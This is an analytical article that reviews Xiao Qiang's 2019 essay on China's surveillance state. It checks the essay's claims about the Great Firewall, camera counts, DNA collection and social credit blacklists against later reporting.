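# Xiao Qiang's "The Road to Digital Unfreedom": the 2019 essay on China's surveillance state and how its claims have held up

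## The essay, its author and its reception

Xiao Qiang's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, subtitled "President Xi's Surveillance State", is a fifteen-page essay on how the Chinese government uses digital technology to monitor its population routinely and at scale in order to control it. It appeared in the January 2019 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly of the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation funded by Congress. Xiao argues that under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, the state was joining up systems that had grown separately: internet censorship, cameras, biometric databases, and a planned Social Credit System for recording whether people and firms obey laws and keep obligations. He thought the combined systems would let officials identify opponents and stop them before they acted.

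Xiao trained as a physicist. According to the biographical note in his *China's Role in Global Digital Repression* (2023), he studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and was a doctoral student in astrophysics at Notre Dame when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. He turned to human rights work full time and ran Human Rights in China, a New York organisation, from 1991 to 2002. He won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2001. According to the Hoover Institution (2021), he launched China Digital Times, a bilingual site that collects and translates material from the Chinese internet, in autumn 2003. He has taught at Berkeley since 2003, and when the essay appeared he directed the Counter-Power Lab at its School of Information. He therefore knows Chinese censorship from years of daily work, and he openly opposes the government he describes.

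### The argument

Xiao begins with the internet. The Great Firewall blocks the addresses of banned foreign websites in China and filters traffic across the border. At a 2024 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *The Great Firewall and the CPP's Export of Its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State*, he explained that the name is a nickname for what the government now calls the State Data Cross-Border Security Gateway, a set of institutions, hardware and software. Users usually get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through a remote server that hides from the censor which site they are visiting. The authorities responded with equipment that learns to recognise VPN traffic and cut it, and with "active probing", in which the firewall contacts a suspicious server to see whether it responds like a VPN.

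The importance of the wall itself is debatable. At the same hearing, Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund, which funds tools for getting around censorship, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that most Chinese users never run into the wall because domestic platforms such as WeChat give them little reason to look abroad. He cited a Stanford experiment in which researchers gave students in Beijing circumvention tools. Few students used them to reach the global internet unless the researchers also gave them an incentive.

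Inside the Great Firewall, the main instrument is real-name registration, which requires people to tie their phone and online accounts to a verified legal identity. According to Deng, Demes and Chen in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, social media sites have had to register users' real names since 2012, and the standard check is a code sent by text message. If the phone number is registered to a verified person, entering the code ties the new account to that person too. In 2015, about 130 million mobile users had still not registered. The next year, the authorities ordered their accounts blocked and set a target of 100 percent registration by 30 June 2017.

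Xiao describes a series of tighter rules around these two systems. A 2013 court ruling allowed up to three years in prison for a defamatory rumour that 500 people reposted or 5,000 viewed. The 2016 cybersecurity law required companies to censor, to supply information to investigators and, in some cases, to store data inside China. Regulators also began summoning company managers for formal warnings, 820 times in 2015 and 2,003 times in 2017. Deng and colleagues give the same two figures, but apparently from the same compilation, so they do not independently confirm Xiao's.

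Xiao then discusses the collection of face, voice and DNA data, social credit, and the technology companies, which he presents as willing partners that share data in return for light regulation. He turns last to artificial intelligence, which he presents as the technology that would combine clues from all these channels.

Xiao calls the "ability to persistently link people's identities and activities" the constant thread running through the list, from social credit and real-name accounts to the identity checks for posting a parcel or boarding a bus. A camera image or a chat message is of limited use to the police until it can be tied to a particular person. Once it is linked to a national identity number, it joins that person's taxes, debts and traffic fines, and every later record can go into the same file.

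The link is weaker for people who know how to break it. In 2024 Xiao told the House Select Committee on the CCP about Ruan Xiaohuan, a cybersecurity specialist who began writing an anonymous blog, ProgramThink, on evading censorship in 2009. Shanghai police arrested him in May 2021, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison. It took the authorities twelve years to catch him, even though the systems the essay describes were expanding for most of that time.

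Even granting the link, Xiao's conclusion requires a further step. Knowing who did what helps the police find someone afterwards, but predicting what that person will do next requires some method of inference, and Xiao does not describe one. It therefore helps to sort his claims by status.

| Part of the argument | Reported as done | Reported as official plan or proposal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
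| Internet and companies | Real-name rules, the cybersecurity law, the campaign against VPNs | A 1 percent state stake in large technology firms, with board seats | Foreign technology companies may soon contribute to the system |
| Cameras and biometrics | 176 million cameras by 2017; 54 million DNA records | Full camera coverage of specified areas, and 100 million DNA records, by 2020 | Xinjiang's policing methods may spread nationwide within months |
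| Social credit | Travel restrictions on millions of people | An entry on every citizen by 2020 | Serious repercussions for people whose politics draw official disapproval |
| Artificial intelligence | Cameras that register gender, clothing and height | World leadership by 2030 | The state will stop opposition in advance |

The claim in the bottom right-hand cell, about predicting protests, made the essay notable, but Xiao is inconsistent about how certain it is. Early on, he writes that officials "can" use big data to anticipate protests. Towards the end, he writes that AI "might" be used to predict them, and in the final paragraph that it "will" empower the state to "identify and quash opposition in advance". He gives no example of the police using these methods to foresee and prevent a protest.

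### Sources and omissions

Most of the essay's 44 notes cite journalism, including reports from Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the BBC. Much of the material on voice and DNA collection comes from Human Rights Watch. Xiao cites few official documents. He cites one government planning paper on social credit directly, twice, but relies on articles in *Science* and the *New York Times* for the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and on Reuters and a business newsletter for the cybersecurity law. Four notes cite his own China Digital Times, including the note for the phrase about linking identities and activities. The sources vary a good deal in quality, and his source for the scoring system run by Alibaba, the e-commerce company, is a 2016 article by a pseudonymous writer in the online magazine *The Artifice*.

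The essay's only original data is a count by the Counter-Power Lab, which identified 1,382 blocked domain names, including those of Google, YouTube and Facebook. Xiao cites his own 2017 testimony to a congressional commission for this count. He also writes that the firewall blocks tens of thousands of websites. The two numbers are compatible if the lab's list is incomplete, but he doesn't explain how the lab chose or tested sites.

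The essay is a synthesis of existing reporting, and most of its factual claims are as reliable as that reporting. Its weakness is the forecast in the last paragraph, which is not based on any reporting.

Xiao's omissions on Xinjiang are harder to understand. He calls the western region, where most Uyghurs live, a "frontline laboratory" for surveillance, but he mentions neither the detention camps there nor the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that pools personal data and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Both existed when he was writing, and the IJOP was China's closest equivalent to the combined system he was predicting. The passage may simply have been out of date. His sources on social credit run to November 2018, but he cites nothing on Xinjiang later than December 2017, about a year before the essay was published.

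### Reception

The essay was one of a group on technology and democracy. Democracy Digest's *Digital technologies transforming authoritarian arsenal, reshaping democratic politics* lists the others as Ronald Deibert's on the trade in personal data behind social media, Steven Feldstein's on the abuse of AI, and Larry Diamond's overview, which raised the prospect of "postmodern totalitarianism".

Within days, a *Washington Post* editorial cited the essay, and the Star Tribune reprinted the editorial. Most of it concerned new censorship rules for short-video apps, and only the closing paragraph drew on Xiao's essay. The editorial writers were more cautious than Xiao. He wrote that technology "will empower" the state to stop opposition in advance, while they wrote that combining the data "could allow" this eventually. The Journal of Democracy's *JoD cited in Washington Post editorial* (2019)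 uses the phrase "may soon enable".

The editorial writers also credited Xiao with the phrases "responsive tyranny" and "digital totalitarian state". Both come from *The Economist*, the first from September 2018 and the second from December 2016. Xiao had put them in quotation marks with a note, but he defines neither. The second matters more because it names the end point he considers possible, which amounts to near-complete control of society through digital technology.

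Scholars have tended to cite the essay for its general picture. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, reports a survey experiment with 4,507 people in mainland China on how learning about digital control changes their feelings and attitudes. Its opening lines cite Xiao for the statement that authoritarian rulers have turned digital technology to their own advantage. A study of why many Chinese users gave up contesting the government online cites him for the narrower point that officials use the internet to watch minorities and dissidents. In 2023, Xiao himself cited the essay for the point that AI can serve surveillance, censorship and manipulation. None of these citations requires the essay's prediction about pre-empting opposition to be true.

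The best counter-argument comes from Stockmann and Luo (2025), who argue in *The Digital Dilemma*, the opening chapter of their book *Governing Digital China*, that state control alone cannot explain how China manages the internet. They reason that platforms make money from data that users generate, and that users who feel too closely watched or censored may post less or switch to a competitor. Large firms therefore have a reason to censor less and to resist handing over user data. These firms also have some power to do so, because the state has come to depend on their expertise and infrastructure.

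Xiao had written that under the new laws the authorities "can freely access nearly all personal information". That claim is about legal power, while Stockmann and Luo describe what firms do in practice, so both could be right. But a system that combines everyone's records needs the data to arrive routinely and in bulk. A legal right to demand the data is not enough if the largest holders delay handing it over, which is a problem for Xiao's argument.

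### Xiao's later verdicts

Democracy Digest quotes the journalist Christina Larson, who reported that Xiao called China's data-driven government "a digital totalitarian state" in a 2018 *Washington Post* article, apparently without qualification. He is more cautious in the essay, where he describes China as "well on its way" to a responsive tyranny and "perhaps even" to a totalitarian one.

The pandemic was an early test of Xiao's claims. In a February 2020 commentary carried by the Taipei Times (2020), he wrote that the government was using face, image and voice recognition to "anticipate and suppress any potential criticism". He also described millions of people flooding social media with grief and anger after the death of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had punished for warning about the virus. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the technology could anticipate criticism,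 it failed to do so when that mattered most, and Xiao conceded that Xi's dictatorship was "far from 'perfect'".

By 2023, Xiao was describing prediction as current practice. He wrote that government agencies "track activity, predict activity, and take preemptive action" against perceived threats. His only reference for this is a 2019 policy brief whose title concerns "safe cities", the surveillance packages that the Chinese company Huawei sells abroad. That is thin support for a claim about policing within China. He headed the passage "Chinese Digital Authoritarianism", a less severe term than totalitarianism.

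Before the House Select Committee on the CCP in July 2024 he said that China was giving the world "a blueprint for establishing a digital totalitarian state". AI, he argued, depends on gathering huge amounts of data in one place and so tends to favour centralised governments over democracies. He also said that tens of millions of Chinese people were getting round the firewall, and that without it the People's Republic would in time cease to exist. (One detail of the testimony looks wrong. He had the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, running the firewall since 2008, but Deng and colleagues date its predecessor to 2011 and the agency itself to 2014.)

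At a discussion hosted by the National Endowment for Democracy, Xiao described the goal as "state control at machine speed". The speakers agreed that control was not absolute. They noted that VPNs often work in China until the authorities cut them off at politically sensitive moments.

Xiao's most recent assessment comes from a Chinese-language interview that Radio Free Asia published on 30 July 2026, *萧强：民主与专制新冷战开打 “AI柔术”思维对抗庞大国家机器*. He said that AI had strengthened the state's ability to control and manipulate people to an astonishing degree, and that what he used to call digital authoritarianism was moving rapidly towards digital totalitarianism. This is close to what he wrote in 2019. Seven and a half years later, he thinks the danger has grown, but he still places digital totalitarianism in the future and has not said how anyone would recognise it.

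## Collecting the data: cameras, biometrics, online accounts and companies

Before a camera image can be added to a person's file, a computer has to identify the face in it. A detection program finds the face in the image and scales it to a standard size. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of known people until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The computer compares the new template with those in a database and scores the similarity of each pair. If the best score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a match and returns the name or identity number stored with that template.

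A high threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police want, for instance when the light is bad or the face is half turned. A larger database makes false matches more likely, because every extra entry is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough.

Face recognition is easiest at a door, where people walk right up to the terminal. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026) describes a 2024 contract for a surveillance system at a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang. The contract specifies 15 face-recognition terminals for the canteen and building entrances, each able to store 50,000 faces and identify a student in under 0.2 seconds. The school already knows who its students are, which also makes them easier to identify. If a student breaks curfew, the terminal sends an alert with a photograph.

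Recognising faces on a street is much harder. Chinese state media have claimed that Skynet, a state video-surveillance programme begun in 2005, can scan the whole population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. Dahlia Peterson of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that such claims ignore "glaring technical limitations". Even if the figure were true, it would be less impressive than it sounds. In an invented example, cameras scan 10 million people in a city each day, 1,000 of them are on a wanted list, and the system spots 99.8 percent of those, giving 998 correct alerts. The number of wrong alerts depends on how often the system mistakes other passers-by for people on the list.

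| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Wrong alerts per day | Share of all alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | about 20,000 | 5 percent |
| 0.01 percent | about 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in a million | about 10 | 99 percent |

At an error rate of 0.2 percent, which is one way to read the state media's figure, only one alert in 21 would be right. Longer lists produce more false matches. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search against 1.4 billion people would return about 1,400 strangers for every face. Police therefore have to search shorter lists or check the results by hand. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang, 2025), reports that a former police officer in Xinjiang compared people's identity cards with the cameras' results and found that the cameras often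 had the wrong person.

Face matching is still useful to the police. In a 2020 self-review, *乌海市“雪亮工程”自查总结报告*, the Public Security Bureau of Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia, credits its video systems with the capture of 550 fugitives in 2019. The bureau also reports matching photographs to more than 60 people on the political police's watch list and to just over ten criminal offenders. It gives no count of false matches, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

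Police may not need an image of someone's face to search for them on camera. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that large language models, AI systems trained on text, can let officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. The cameras Xiao described could already register clothing, but searching by description is newer. Weber presents it as a capability and doesn't give an example of police using it.

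### How many cameras?

Xiao wrote that China's network had 176 million cameras by 2017 and that "there were plans" for 626 million by 2020. Both numbers come from the market-research firm IHS Markit, and Xiao took them from Hersey (2017), *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years*. Hersey's article gives 176 million as the figure for 2016 and 626 million as a market forecast, not a government plan.

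Also, not all these cameras belonged to Skynet, although Xiao's wording implies that they did. According to the South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?*, state media reported in 2017 that Skynet had more than 20 million cameras, while IHS Markit estimated that the whole country had over 170 million. Local authorities ran their own systems in places such as kindergartens, restaurant kitchens and taxis. If the state media were right, Xiao made Skynet seem about eight times as large as it was.

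It is hard to say whether the 626 million cameras ever arrived, because most of the later figures seem to recycle one another:

- **416 million.** ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* reports an estimate by Comparitech, a consumer-technology website, of more than 770 million cameras worldwide, 54 percent of them in China. That makes about 416 million.
- **540 million.** Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China* cites a 2019 projection by IHS Markit for the end of 2021. It too gives China 54 percent, but of a billion cameras. Comparitech may simply have applied IHS Markit's share to a smaller total, in which case the 416 million is not a separate count.
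- **626 million.** Chinascope also lists this number among the "latest statistics and estimates". It is identical to the 2017 forecast, which had apparently become a statistic through repetition.
- **700 million.** This number was in circulation by March 2023, when Firstpost's *Big Brother is watching* used it. Weber repeated it in October 2025 without a source. Kondi takes it from a *Forbes* article and describes all 700 million as facial recognition cameras.

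Comparitech now uses 700 million as well, and says that all of these cameras form Skynet. It cites the number alongside IHS Markit's estimate of a billion cameras worldwide, but IHS Markit had put China's share of that billion at 540 million. Comparitech discloses that it divides 700 million by China's population and multiplies the ratio by each city's population, which gives Shanghai 15,065,778 cameras. Chinascope's *China’s Surveillance State* later reports the same numbers for Shanghai and Beijing without mentioning this method. It describes them as data compiled by an account on X and uses them to compare cities.

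China almost certainly has several hundred million cameras, far more than in 2016. The counts are otherwise not comparable because they mix public with private cameras and forecasts with estimates. They also don't show how many cameras can recognise a face or send pictures to the police. CSET notes that outsiders cannot tell which cameras send data to the central government and which are watched only by local governments.

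### Did Sharp Eyes reach 100 percent?

The second state programme, Sharp Eyes, began in 2015 and extended surveillance to the countryside. CSET traces it to Pingyi, a county of a million people with about 300 police officers, which had installed more than 28,500 cameras by 2016. Residents, rather than software, did much of the watching. They could view the footage through a box on their television and press a button to call the police, and one resident used the system to report a collapsed manhole cover.

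The government did promise in May 2015 to cover all "key public areas" by 2020, as Reuters' *China to increase video surveillance in security push* (2015) reported. Beijing declared 100 percent coverage that October, according to Hersey. Zhao's *為達全域覆蓋監視國民 浙江高清攝像頭猛增* (2020), in the religious-freedom magazine *Bitter Winter*, cites official figures that Zhejiang province had 2.53 million devices by 2018, covering 99.73 percent of key public areas. Officials decide which areas are key, so this doesn't mean that cameras cover 99.73 percent of the province.

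CSET found no public report that the whole country had met the target, but thought it had come very close. Xiao's source said the system would also be "fully networked", which looks unlikely to have happened nationwide by December 2020, because one of the first 48 demonstration cities was still short of it that July. Police in the city, Wuhai, which had an approved budget of 85 million yuan, reported that they had connected more than 7,000 cameras to the shared platform, a networking rate of 85 percent.

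### DNA and voices

Xiao reported that the police held 54 million DNA records and aimed for 100 million by 2020. *Genomic surveillance* (June 2020), by researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, used more than 700 public sources, including tenders and police social media posts, to estimate that the database probably held more than 100 million profiles and possibly 140 million. A later journal article, *Expanding DNA database effectiveness*, cites a figure of over 80 million, but this covers only men and boys, so it is not directly comparable with ASPI's total. The police probably met the 100 million target, although the evidence is an outside estimate and not an official count.

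The number of DNA records is a poor measure of what the police can do with them. Xiao does not mention the national campaign that the Ministry of Public Security launched in November 2017 to sample men who were not suspected of anything. The full ASPI report, *Inside China's DNA dragnet*, explains that a father passes his Y chromosome to his son almost unchanged, so men in the same paternal line have nearly the same Y-chromosome profile. Police draw up family trees and take blood from a few men in each line. When they later find an unknown man's DNA, they can match its profile to a family and use the tree to work out which relatives to investigate.

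Henan province tried this first. Between 2014 and 2016, its police sampled 5.3 million men, about a tenth of the province's male population. Combined with the family trees, these samples gave police genetic coverage of 98.71 percent of the province's men. ASPI estimates that the national campaign targeted 35 to 70 million men and boys. In one town in Fujian, police took more than 1,500 samples from children in kindergartens and primary schools. A Y-chromosome match can only identify a group of male relatives, not one man, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the family tree.

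In Tibet, police sampled women as well as men. In Citizen Lab's *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (2022), Dirks estimates that they took between about 919,000 and 1.2 million samples from June 2016 to July 2022, equal to a quarter to a third of the population. One motive for building the national database was to solve crimes. *Expanding DNA database effectiveness* recounts that in 2016 DNA led police to Gao Chengyong, who confessed to a series of rapes and murders with 11 victims, including an eight-year-old girl, and that state media then pressed for a national database. *Inside China's DNA dragnet* quotes a provincial edition of the *People's Daily* as saying that the campaign would help police both to solve cases and to "manage and control society".

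Much less is known about the collection of voices. Voice recognition works much like face recognition, but uses a template of the speaker's voice. Xiao's figure of 70,000 samples covers only Anhui, the home province of the speech-technology company iFlytek, in 2015. That is roughly one for every 900 of the province's around 60 million residents. Xiao also reported that the ministry and iFlytek began pilots in 2017 to identify particular voices on phone calls. ASPI lists voiceprints among the biometrics that police collected in Xinjiang and Tibet, but gives no national total. The essay's evidence that voice recognition was spreading "around China" is one province's count and some pilots.

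### Privacy law

When Xiao wrote that privacy protections were lacking, China had no general law on personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometrics as sensitive, and companies normally need a person's separate consent to use them. Anyone who installs face-recognition equipment in a public place must also post signs, and may use the images only for public security unless the person pictured agrees to other uses.

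This restricts shops that want to recognise their customers, but it does little to restrict the police, because public security is the permitted purpose. State bodies do not need a person's consent to carry out their legal duties, and they need not notify the person if doing so would interfere with those duties. Xiao's complaint is out of date as a description of what companies may do, but it is still largely correct about the state. Written limits may not have restrained the police much anyway. ASPI argued in 2020, before the new law, that compulsory DNA collection from people outside any investigation already broke Chinese law.

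### Companies inside China

The state has since taken at least one of the 1 percent company stakes that Xiao reported as a proposal. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. A board seat lets officials influence the company's decisions, but it does not by itself give the police access to user data.

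Hersey, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in 2017 that the Chinese state owned 42 percent of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. Companies also run much of the system day to day. In Wuhai, the police choose where cameras should go, telecom operators install and maintain them, and the city pays an annual rent. The police see this as a way to save money.

Xiao also worried about foreign internet companies, but most of his examples have not held up. Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search app that would have linked each search to a phone number and, through real-name registration, to a person. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had courted Beijing for years and had even asked Xi to choose a Chinese name for his daughter, but in October 2019 he said the two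 sides had never been able to agree on terms. Apple is the exception. When Xiao was writing, it had already given way by removing more than 600 VPN apps from its Chinese store and arranging for a Chinese partner to take over iCloud services in the mainland.

### Foreign suppliers

American companies had been supplying the system for well over a decade when Xiao forecast that foreign technology companies might soon contribute to it. Kang's investigation draws on leaked emails, procurement records, classified blueprints and more than 100 interviews. The blueprints show that IBM worked in 2009 with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, the programme to digitise China's police. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the US imposed sanctions. In 2019, Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition".

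Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the surveillance state. The individual sales are well documented, but the broader claim is harder to prove because purchase records don't show how much the police depended on what they bought. Engineers who worked in Xinjiang did tell Kang that foreign software was irreplaceable there. IBM called its past dealings "old, stale interactions", and it and most of the other companies that replied said they had followed the law. A trade lawyer Kang consulted spoke only of "possible violations". Sales fell considerably from 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the equipment.

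They haven't replaced all of it. Kondi, who works for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched some 420,000 government-approved projects in Xinjiang for mentions of data centres. The results included the Yanqi school contract, which cost 796,900 yuan (about $113,000) and called for Intel processors and Nvidia or AMD gaming graphics cards. None of these chips is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. C4ADS (2026) recommends requiring exporters to verify where such equipment ends up. That would be difficult for parts that any computer shop sells, and the contract suggests that limits on advanced AI chips will do little to stop this sort of surveillance.

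Kondi warns readers not to generalise from the Yanqi case, and the documents show what the school ordered but not what the supplier installed. C4ADS's summary also lists "facial recognition hardware" among the American technology, although the terminals in the contract are from Hikvision.

### Exports

Xiao feared that China would sell its censorship and surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments, and it has. Kang names Iran and Russia among the buyers of its surveillance technology. The clearest evidence of censorship exports is a September 2025 leak of more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for filtering and monitoring a whole country's internet traffic, much as the Great Firewall does. Its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

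These governments already wanted to censor before they bought from the Chinese company Geedge. Pakistan had used a filtering system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and switched to Geedge after Sandvine withdrew.

Camera buyers have even more ordinary motives, and not all of them are dictatorships. Hersey reported that Hikvision had a fifth of the world market in 2017, when its cameras were monitoring a US Army base in Missouri and were part of the police surveillance system in Memphis. Demand for police cameras is also strong in places with very different governments. According to Comparitech, the police in Bangalore have mapped over 535,000 public and private cameras to help detect crime, and Lahore has mapped 400,000 private ones. Comparitech doesn't report who made them. A city that wants fewer burglaries may buy the cheapest good camera without any interest in Xi's ideas about government,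 but a later government with worse intentions could use it just as well.

Kondi points to another way Beijing might gain access to foreign citizens' records, even if their governments never buy a surveillance system. Chinese planners want data centres in Xinjiang to store and process data for neighbouring countries in Central Asia, and Chinese law can compel state-owned companies to hand over data. For now this is a plan, and Kondi documents no case of it happening.

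## Social credit: what the essay expected and what was built

Xiao expected the Social Credit System to add an assessment of each person's behaviour to the data from cameras and DNA databases. He described an entry on every citizen by 2020, repercussions for political activity, and "a comprehensive score" covering personal behaviour as well as finances that could decide applications for loans, jobs and visas.

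China has no such score, and according to MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* (2022) an all-encompassing one was never part of the plan. MERICS is the Berlin institute where Vincent Brussee has studied the system, and its analysts worked from almost 2,500 national, provincial and city documents. They found that the government had built files on whether people and firms obey the law, along with blacklists of serious offenders. (Xiao took some of his own facts from an earlier paper by the same institute.)

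Xiao appears to misread one piece of his evidence. Straight after describing the scores, he quotes a government document that calls for "the widespread use of unified social-credit codes". These codes are identification numbers and carry no rating. The state gave them to companies and other organisations so that different agencies could recognise the same firm, while citizens already had national identity numbers.

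The correction was available when Xiao wrote. A year earlier, *Jeremy Daum on China’s Social Credit System* (2018), an item on Xiao's own website, China Digital Times, had warned that much of the coverage exaggerated the system or confused separate schemes. Two months before the essay appeared, Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese regulations, also explained in China Law & Policy's *What’s the T on China’s Social Credit System?* (2018) that there was no "score".

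The social credit system originated in the 1990s, when officials wanted credit ratings for rural people and small firms that had no financial history. After 2011 they widened its aim to cover food-safety scandals, pollution, fraud and other lawbreaking, and in 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan that Xiao describes. Companies have been the main target. The plan also covers government agencies but not Communist Party organisations.

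### Four schemes with one name

"Social credit" can refer to at least four different things, and Xiao moves between them without saying so.

| Scheme | Who supplies the data | Who decides | What follows | How a person gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government credit files | Courts, ministries and local agencies | The agency that issued the licence or penalty | Repeated minor offences can lead to a blacklisting | Some entries expire; serious ones require "credit repair" |
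| Blacklists | Courts and agencies | The court or agency in charge of each list | Several agencies impose penalties together | Comply, then apply to the body that made the listing |
| City point schemes | Mostly city agencies' own records | The city | Small perks | Nobody has to join |
| Sesame Credit | Alibaba's shopping and other user data, plus the courts' list of debtors | The company | Better treatment for high scorers | Users opt in |

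The government files are huge but contain little revealing information. The national platform held 37 billion items by the end of July 2019, Asia Times reported. The public website, Credit China, carried 197 million of them, of which 156 million were notices of administrative permission. MERICS found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident in the model cities it examined, many of which claimed more than a billion items each. The entry on every citizen that Xiao wrote about may therefore literally exist, but most entries contain very little.

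The city schemes use points, and MERICS compares them to airline loyalty programmes. Only about 5 percent of people in Xiamen had activated an account, compared with 1.5 percent in Wuhu and 15 percent in Hangzhou. Some early plans were closer to what Xiao feared. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms to penalise people who played video games, but never did. Officials in Weihai decided to leave jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees out of the city's scheme. The central government has since banned punishments for low scores.

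Xiao wrote, citing the pseudonymous 2016 article, that Alibaba's Sesame Credit collects data on people's friends, purchases and social media remarks. He presented it as an example of the wider system, but Deng and colleagues point out that it is a private, opt-in product that people sometimes mistake for a government one. MERICS adds that the government kept the technology companies out of the official system because it feared side effects and a backlash.

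The separation between state and commercial systems was not complete, however. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court worked with Sesame Credit to pressure people who had ignored court judgments. Legal Daily (2016) reported that the company had cut the scores of more than 550,000 of them or penalised them in other ways, and that over 36,000 then paid. The court's list affected commercial scores, but the report doesn't show that Alibaba gave the court shopping data.

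### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

Most blacklisted people are on the judgment-debtor blacklist, the courts' public list of people found able to pay a judgment but refusing to. Deng and colleagues report that there were 14.21 million blacklist records nationwide at the end of 2018, and that the courts had issued 12.77 million of them (90 percent).

Suppose a court orders a man to repay a loan and he doesn't. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2013 rules, the enforcement notice the court sends him must warn him about the list. The creditor can then apply to have him listed, or the court can list him on its own initiative. Either way, the court issues a written decision that takes effect the day it is made.

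The court's amended rules of 2017 give six grounds for listing, including refusing to pay when able to, hiding assets, failing to report property and breaking an order that limits spending. A court may not list someone solely for refusing to pay if he has provided adequate security or if the assets it has already frozen would cover the debt.

In March 2014, the court and seven other bodies, including the police ministry, the banking regulator, the civil aviation authority and the national railway company, agreed to restrict everyone on the list. If the debtor is a company, the restrictions also apply to its legal representative and the managers responsible. The court also publishes debtors' names. *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (Cao, 2016) shows their details displayed on an electronic screen at Shanghai Railway Station.

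When the man tries to book a flight, his identity card or passport number identifies him as blacklisted and the airline refuses the sale, as Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) explains, and no stage of the process uses a score.

A listing normally lasts two years, and the court can add one to three more for serious violence or repeated misconduct. These time limits don't apply to someone listed only for refusing to pay when able to. The court may remove a debtor early if he pays. According to a government summary of the official blacklists, removal requests go to the body that made the listing, so he has to apply to the court. Once the court reports the removal, Credit China has three working days to take down his entry.

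Some people get around the restrictions. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor surnamed Gu in Jiangsu province who still bought plane and high-speed rail tickets. He took 25 trips abroad and gave large sums to video-game streamers. With his own account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him. In 2025, Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying judgments.

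The number of people on the list fell in both 2024 and 2025. A court official called this a "positive signal" that enforcement was working, but the total could also have fallen because judges were listing fewer people.

### The 11 million travellers

Xiao wrote that, by mid-2018, "poor social-credit scores" had restricted more than 11 million people in buying air tickets and 4.25 million in buying high-speed rail tickets. The figures are real, but they aren't counts of people and have nothing to do with scores.

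These figures match those in Robbins (2018), *Over 15 Million Flights and Train Trips Blocked by China's Social Credit*, which gives totals of 11.14 million flights and 4.25 million high-speed rail tickets for 1 May 2018. Robbins attributes these to a collection of more than a dozen national blacklists. But they fit between two totals that the Supreme People's Court published for judgment debtors alone, one reported by Cao (2018), in *Millions of trips banned in 2017 for noncompliance with court rulings*, and the other in China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). The court's list is therefore almost certainly the source.

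| Running total up to | Flights blocked | Train journeys blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2016 | 5.34 million | 1.88 million | Legal Daily |
| End of 2017 | 9.36 million | 3.67 million | Cao (2018) |
| 1 May 2018 | 11.14 million | 4.25 million | Robbins |
| May 2018 | 11.22 million | 4.27 million | China Daily |
| End of 2018 | 17.46 million | 5.47 million | Deng and colleagues |
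| 9 July 2019 | 27.3 million | nearly 6 million | Xinhua |

The total counts each refused purchase, so one person can appear in it many times. Listed debtors are barred from both planes and high-speed trains, so a count of people would have produced the same number for each. The court had listed 10.59 million individuals and companies by June 2018, so Xiao may have been roughly right, by accident, about how many people had faced a travel ban at some point.

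Xiao wasn't the only one to make this mistake. WHYY's *China bars millions from travel for 'social credit' offenses* correctly reports the flight figure as the number of times travelers were refused, but reports the rail figure as 5.5 million people. In August 2019, Asia Times still attributed the refusals to low scores.

### Eleven years of rules and no law

The 2014 plan set broad aims and left much of the detail to ministries and cities, which added their own offences. Joint rules from 2018 extended flight bans to people punished for misconduct at airports or on planes, such as making hoax threats, using forged identity documents or blocking a check-in counter. During the pandemic, some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask.

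The central government then tried to restrain this. MERICS describes guidance from 2019 and 2020, including a State Council document of December 2020, that narrowed the most serious category of offence to serious breaches of the law that also involved a further harm, such as a major threat to health and safety or disruption of the market. The guidance also standardised the procedures for informing people and removing them from lists, but still let local authorities write supplementary rules.

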